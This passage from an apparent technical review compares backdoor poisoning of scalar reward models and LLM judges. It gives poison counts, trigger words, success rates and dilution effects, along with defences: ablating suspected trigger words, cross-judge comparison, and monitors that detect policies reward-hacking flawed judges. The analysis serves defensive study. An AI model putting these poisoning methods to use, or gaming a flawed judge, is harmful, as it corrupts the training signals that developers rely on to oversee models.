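The simplest advantage of AI labels against poisoning is that they remove the anonymous annotator, on whom the attack by Rando and Tramèr depended. That advantage is smaller if the judge learned from people's choices. NVIDIA's training data includes votes from a public website, so anonymous people can still influence the judge. DeepSeek reports needing only a few human annotations, and a developer in that position can vet the people who provide them.

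AI labels are also easy to replace. If a developer discovers that a judge or rubric was bad, they can have another judge relabel the same 100,000 pairs without hiring annotators again. Models trained on the old labels still need retraining.

The greatest advantage of AI feedback may be that the developer can delete a suspicious word from an answer and rerun the judge to see whether the verdict changes. Rerunning it on the unchanged answer is of little use, since a backdoored judge will repeat its mistake. A few people could run the same test on a few pairs, but a judge makes it possible to test thousands of words.

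The labels can show which words to try deleting. In the example with 100,000 pairs, the triggered answer wins all 3,920 pairs in which only one answer has the trigger. If the trigger had no influence, the triggered answer would win about 1,960 of them, with a standard deviation of 31. Even a word that appeared in only 20 such pairs would stand out if the answer containing it won every time, because the chance of that is about one in a million for a word with no influence. Some harmless words would stand out too, since they occur mainly in good answers, but deleting them should rarely change the verdict. This check would miss a trigger based on style.

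Developers can also compare the labels of two judges. In tests by Hahm and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ordinary disagreements could therefore hide a small number of corrupted labels, unless the developer looks for what the disputed answers have in common. With three judges, a majority vote would overrule a single backdoored judge on clear cases, but it would fail if the judges shared a poisoned base model or dataset.

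With direct AI reward, the developer has to save the answers and scores produced during training to run similar checks. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads such logs without knowing which flaw the judge has. In all six runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the agent estimated when this began to within 82 steps of the reference step, and usually to within 16. Simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six. The agent can find a flaw only after the policy has started to exploit it.

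The word counts have the same limit. A trigger too rare to show up in the labels is also too rare to corrupt many of them, but it remains in the judge. The trigger may be common in answers from a different model, so the developer has to repeat the check whenever the judge is used on a new set of answers.

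## Side by side: examples needed, concealment and clean accuracy

Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on judges and security. Eight of them attack a judge, and only BadJudge poisons a judge's training data. No experiment seems to poison scalar models and judges in the same way, so the table puts scalar models next to the two kinds of judge, each at the lowest poison rate tested.

| | Scalar reward model | Pointwise judge | Pairwise judge |
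|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rando and Tramèr | Tong and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
| Base model | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B |
| Training examples | About 42,500 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Lowest poison rate | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Poison count at that rate | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacker access | Inputs and labels | Full | Full |
| Trigger | "SUDO", end of the prompt | "cf", start of the response | "cf", start of the response |
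| Meaning of success | The rejected reply gets the higher reward | The response gets 5 out of 5 | The attacker's chatbot wins |
| Success, before → after | 26.7% → 57.5% (7B), 23.7% → 54.9% (13B) | 2.5% → 76.3% | About 23% → 98.8% |
| Clean accuracy, before → after | 73.1% → 74.5% (7B), 76.6% → 75.0% (13B) | 45.0% → 22.5% | 78.75% → 53.8% (at 10% poison) |
| Reference for clean accuracy | Human labels | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
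| Test size | About 2,200 pairs | 80 responses | 80 comparisons |

The success rates are on different scales, because completely reversing a scalar model's preferences would give a success rate of only about 75%, while the rate for a judge can reach 100%.

### How few examples were enough

A set of 212 poisoned pairs reversed about two thirds of the 7B scalar model's choices, and 1,000 poisoned examples made the pointwise judge give most of the poor answers a 5. Neither team tried fewer, so both numbers are upper limits on what an attacker needs. The numbers differ mostly because the experimenters chose different poisoning rates and dataset sizes.

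Both minimums are probably lower, since doubling the poison should matter a lot close to a threshold. Doubling it to 1% barely changed the 7B scalar model's accuracy on triggered pairs, which went from 42.5% to 42.3%. Doubling the judge's poison to 2,000 examples lowered the success rate from 76.3% to 67.5%, but with 80 test answers that difference could easily be chance. Sanderson and colleagues also reversed triggered pairs in the harmlessness data, but they measured how the finished policies replied, so their results don't show how few pairs are enough to poison the reward model.

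The closest comparison is between attackers who control only inputs and labels, as a dishonest annotator does. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to compromise the scalar model. At 10%, the pointwise judge gave top scores to only 25% of the attacker's answers, and the pairwise judge preferred the attacker's chatbot no more often than before poisoning. In both studies, the experimenters drew the examples at random, inserted a fixed string and set the labels. Taken at face value, the results show that 212 poisoned pairs affected the scalar model more than 10,000 poisoned examples affected either judge.

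That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the poisoned labels differed. Rando and Tramèr reversed the label on every poisoned pair, so all 212 labels contradicted the original annotator. Tong and colleagues gave every poisoned example the winning label, even if it already had that label, so about a fifth of the pointwise labels and perhaps half of the pairwise ones were correct anyway. A real annotator could leave the trigger out of answers that deserve a 5, which would produce data like that of the full-access attack, where 1,000 false scores were enough. Test error can't explain why 8,000 false scores worked worse than 1,000, since the 25% is uncertain by only about 9 points.

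If the studies are instead matched by the position of the trigger, the judge looks at least as easy to corrupt as the scalar models. With 1% poison and a trigger in the reply, the scalar models of Shen and colleagues chose the wrong reply 82% to 91% of the time, and the pairwise judge preferred the attacker's chatbot in 79 of 80 comparisons. But the judge's attacker had full access, and the judge may only have learned to favour whichever answer came first.

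The studies also differ in task and base model. Even Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA could not avoid these differences when they compared the two designs on clean data.

The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted three backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They varied only which examples were poisoned, keeping the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and attack success ranged from 3% to 80%.

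To find strong sets, a small language model was trained to predict the success of a whole set from its text, and the target model was then fine-tuned on only the most promising sets. On average, this did 30 percentage points better than methods that rank examples one at a time. Ranking can fail because two examples that each work well may teach the model the same thing.

Rando and Tramèr also ranked conversations one at a time when they tried poisoning only the most harmful ones, so their worse result than random selection at 0.5% doesn't show that careful selection is useless. An ordinary annotator couldn't run hundreds of training experiments on the developer's model, although Muhamed and colleagues found that a predictor trained on small-scale runs also worked for full-scale ones. They tested backdoors in models that write answers or code or act as agents, so the size of the effect in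 an evaluator is unknown. Strong and weak examples probably average out when hundreds or thousands are chosen at random.

### Whether the count or the rate matters

Both main experiments used a dataset of fixed size, so the poison count and the poison rate rose together. Neither experiment can show whether the count or the rate matters.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough,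 while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers train evaluators. They taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the others. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. This agrees with the simplified reward formula for scalar models, in which clean pairs never lower the bonus for a trigger. It also fits the scalar results at 0.5% poison, where the difference between the 7B and 13B models could be due to chance.

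In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned example. The clean data they varied independently consisted of harmless instructions. The model therefore always had as many direct counterexamples as poisoned examples.

Such counterexamples can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. But when they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the new model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none from other users. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest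 when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples can't tell whether the task or the trigger predicts the behaviour, because the two always occur together. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, resolve this. They describe it with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

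L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With q = 1 and the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), the formula gives:

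| Poisoned examples | All examples | Poison rate | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.86 |

Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth by adding clean data slightly strengthens the backdoor. Using ten times as much poison at the same rate more than doubles the backdoor's effect.

This model may not fully apply to evaluators. In the German experiment the backdoor had to spread from number lists to conversation, whereas a poisoned judge does the same task in training and in use. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then almost always made the classifier classify those digits as 7, with or without clean data. On digits they had not poisoned, it did so only 9.8% of the time, but 60.5% of the time after they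 added 9,000 clean digits. So an evaluator may not need clean data to learn a trigger on familiar kinds of answers, but such data could help the trigger work on new ones.

The effect depends on the type of clean data. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed it. Preference and judge-training datasets consist largely of clean examples in the same format as the poison, the kind that strengthened the backdoor. A developer who adds more of them to dilute an attack might not weaken it.

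Dilution has limits. With 100,000 clean lists, the Qwen model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. When training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding clean data weakened the effect again. Tong and colleagues' attack still worked at a 1% poison rate with batches of 16, where only about one batch in seven contained any poison. Most of Clarke and colleagues' experiments used two small language models and trained only a small set of added parameters, so their exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

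Counts of poisoned examples also need to account for repeated training. Tong and colleagues trained their judges for one pass over the data, while *AutoBackdoor* trained its paper-reviewing model for three passes over the poisoned reviews.

For the evaluator, the number of poisoned pairs probably matters more than their share of the dataset. If so, a very large preference dataset offers little protection, since 212 pairs would be about 0.001% of a set of 20 million. Nobody seems to have tested this by adding the same poisoned pairs to preference datasets of different sizes. The share may matter more for a policy trained with PPO, as Rando and Tramèr inferred, so a larger dataset could protect the policy without protecting the reward model.

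### Which losses of accuracy are larger than chance

If a model is right on a share p of n test cases, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times as large. For the pointwise judge, with p = 42.5% and n = 80, the margin is 10.8 points. For the 7B scalar model, with p = 74.5% and n = 2,200, it is 1.8 points.

A change in accuracy depends on two measurements, so its margin of error is wider than that of either one. If the measurements are independent, the margin for the change is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The table uses this formula for every change in clean accuracy in the main experiments.

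| Experiment | Changes in clean accuracy | Margin of error for a change, in points | Changes larger than the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, 0.5% to 10% poison | 12 | About 2.6 | 0 |
| Pointwise judge, all triggers and levels of access, 10% poison | 18 | 14 to 15 | 3 |
| Pointwise judge, "cf", 1% to 20% poison | 5 | 14 to 15 | 3 |
| Pairwise judge, all triggers and levels of access, 10% poison | 9 | About 14 | 8 |

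The scalar models show no detectable loss of clean accuracy, and their test was large enough to reveal a loss of 3 points. The pointwise judge's results are much less certain. At 10% poison, it had three clear losses of 17 to 23 points, all with the style or syntax trigger. Chance alone would produce about one such change in eighteen. With the "cf" trigger, accuracy clearly fell at poison rates of 1%, 2% and 20%, but not at 5% or 10%.

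The 5-point drop that Tong and colleagues report in their main text for 1% poison is well within the margin of error, and so is the apparent 12.5-point gain in the attack with access only to inputs. A test would need about 750 answers to distinguish a 5-point change from chance.

The pairwise judge clearly lost accuracy. Eight of its nine drops were between 24 and 35 points, and the ninth was 13.75, almost exactly at the margin. Tong and colleagues attribute the loss with "cf" to the flipped labels, which changed how often each verdict appeared in the training data. A scalar model doesn't have this problem because it doesn't have to output a position.

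These margins are approximate. Each pair of judges graded the same 80 prompts, so comparing their grades answer by answer might detect smaller changes. But the calculation ignores differences between training runs, which could be large.

The two studies also measure accuracy against different references. Guessing would score 50% for the scalar model but only 20% for the pointwise judge, which has to match one of five scores exactly. If GPT-4o-mini gives a 1, a judge that gives a 2 is counted as wrong, the same as one that gives a 5. At 1% poison, the pointwise judge's 22.5% is no better than guessing, but a judge that always scored one point too high would do even worse and could still rank the answers correctly. The accuracy figures therefore can't show which kind of model keeps more of its ability, except that the pairwise judge lost far more than the scalar model did.

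### What a defender can inspect

A false preference label in a scalar reward model's training data can look like an honest disagreement about which reply is better. An inspector has more to check in a generative judge's training data, because a false score may contradict the rubric and the critique, unless the attacker has rewritten the critique to match.

A trained scalar model returns only numbers. Wu showed that random label errors shrink the margins before they noticeably reduce accuracy, but this warning sign is little help against a small backdoor. Even if 0.5% of all labels were swapped at random, the ideal margin for a pair on which 90% of annotators agree would fall only from 2.20 to 2.15. Swapped labels tied to a trigger should change the margins on clean pairs even less.

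The scores become useful once the defender suspects a particular word, because the test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* needs only two more per pair. A reversal of margins over a few hundred pairs, like the one Rando and Tramèr observed, would be strong evidence of a backdoor even if many individual rankings stayed the same.

Testing a judge takes more computation than testing a scalar reward model, because the judge has to write a critique each time, but a critique that contradicts the score may reveal the backdoor.

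A defender can also change a judge's instructions and run it again, which is impossible with an ordinary scalar model. Tong and colleagues gave both their pairwise and pointwise judges worked examples of careful grading, which had mixed effects on the pointwise judges. Against an attacker who controlled inputs and labels, the rate of top scores fell from 25% to 0%. Against an attacker with full access, it fell only from 93.8% to 75%, and clean accuracy dropped from 45% to 25%. Against an attacker who changed only inputs, the rate of top scores rose from 1.25% to 12.5%. New instructions are therefore an unreliable way to expose or disable a backdoor.

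People might also find a backdoor by accident, if words that resemble the trigger activate it. Souly and colleagues tested similar strings and found that their fine-tuned models almost never responded to them. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on a task, under instructions to do whatever passed the grading script. Similar instructions produced harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% in the original model and 15.7% under the exact instructions. Neither of the two main experiments on evaluators seems to include such a test, so it isn't known whether a scalar model or a judge would respond more narrowly to its trigger.

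A developer might instead train a test model on only one annotator's examples and look for strange behaviour. The German experiment shows that this can fail, since the poisoned lists had no visible effect until Clarke and colleagues added clean ones. The method would probably work better for preference labels, because a reward model trained only on reversed pairs should score the worse reply higher even without the trigger, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal that.
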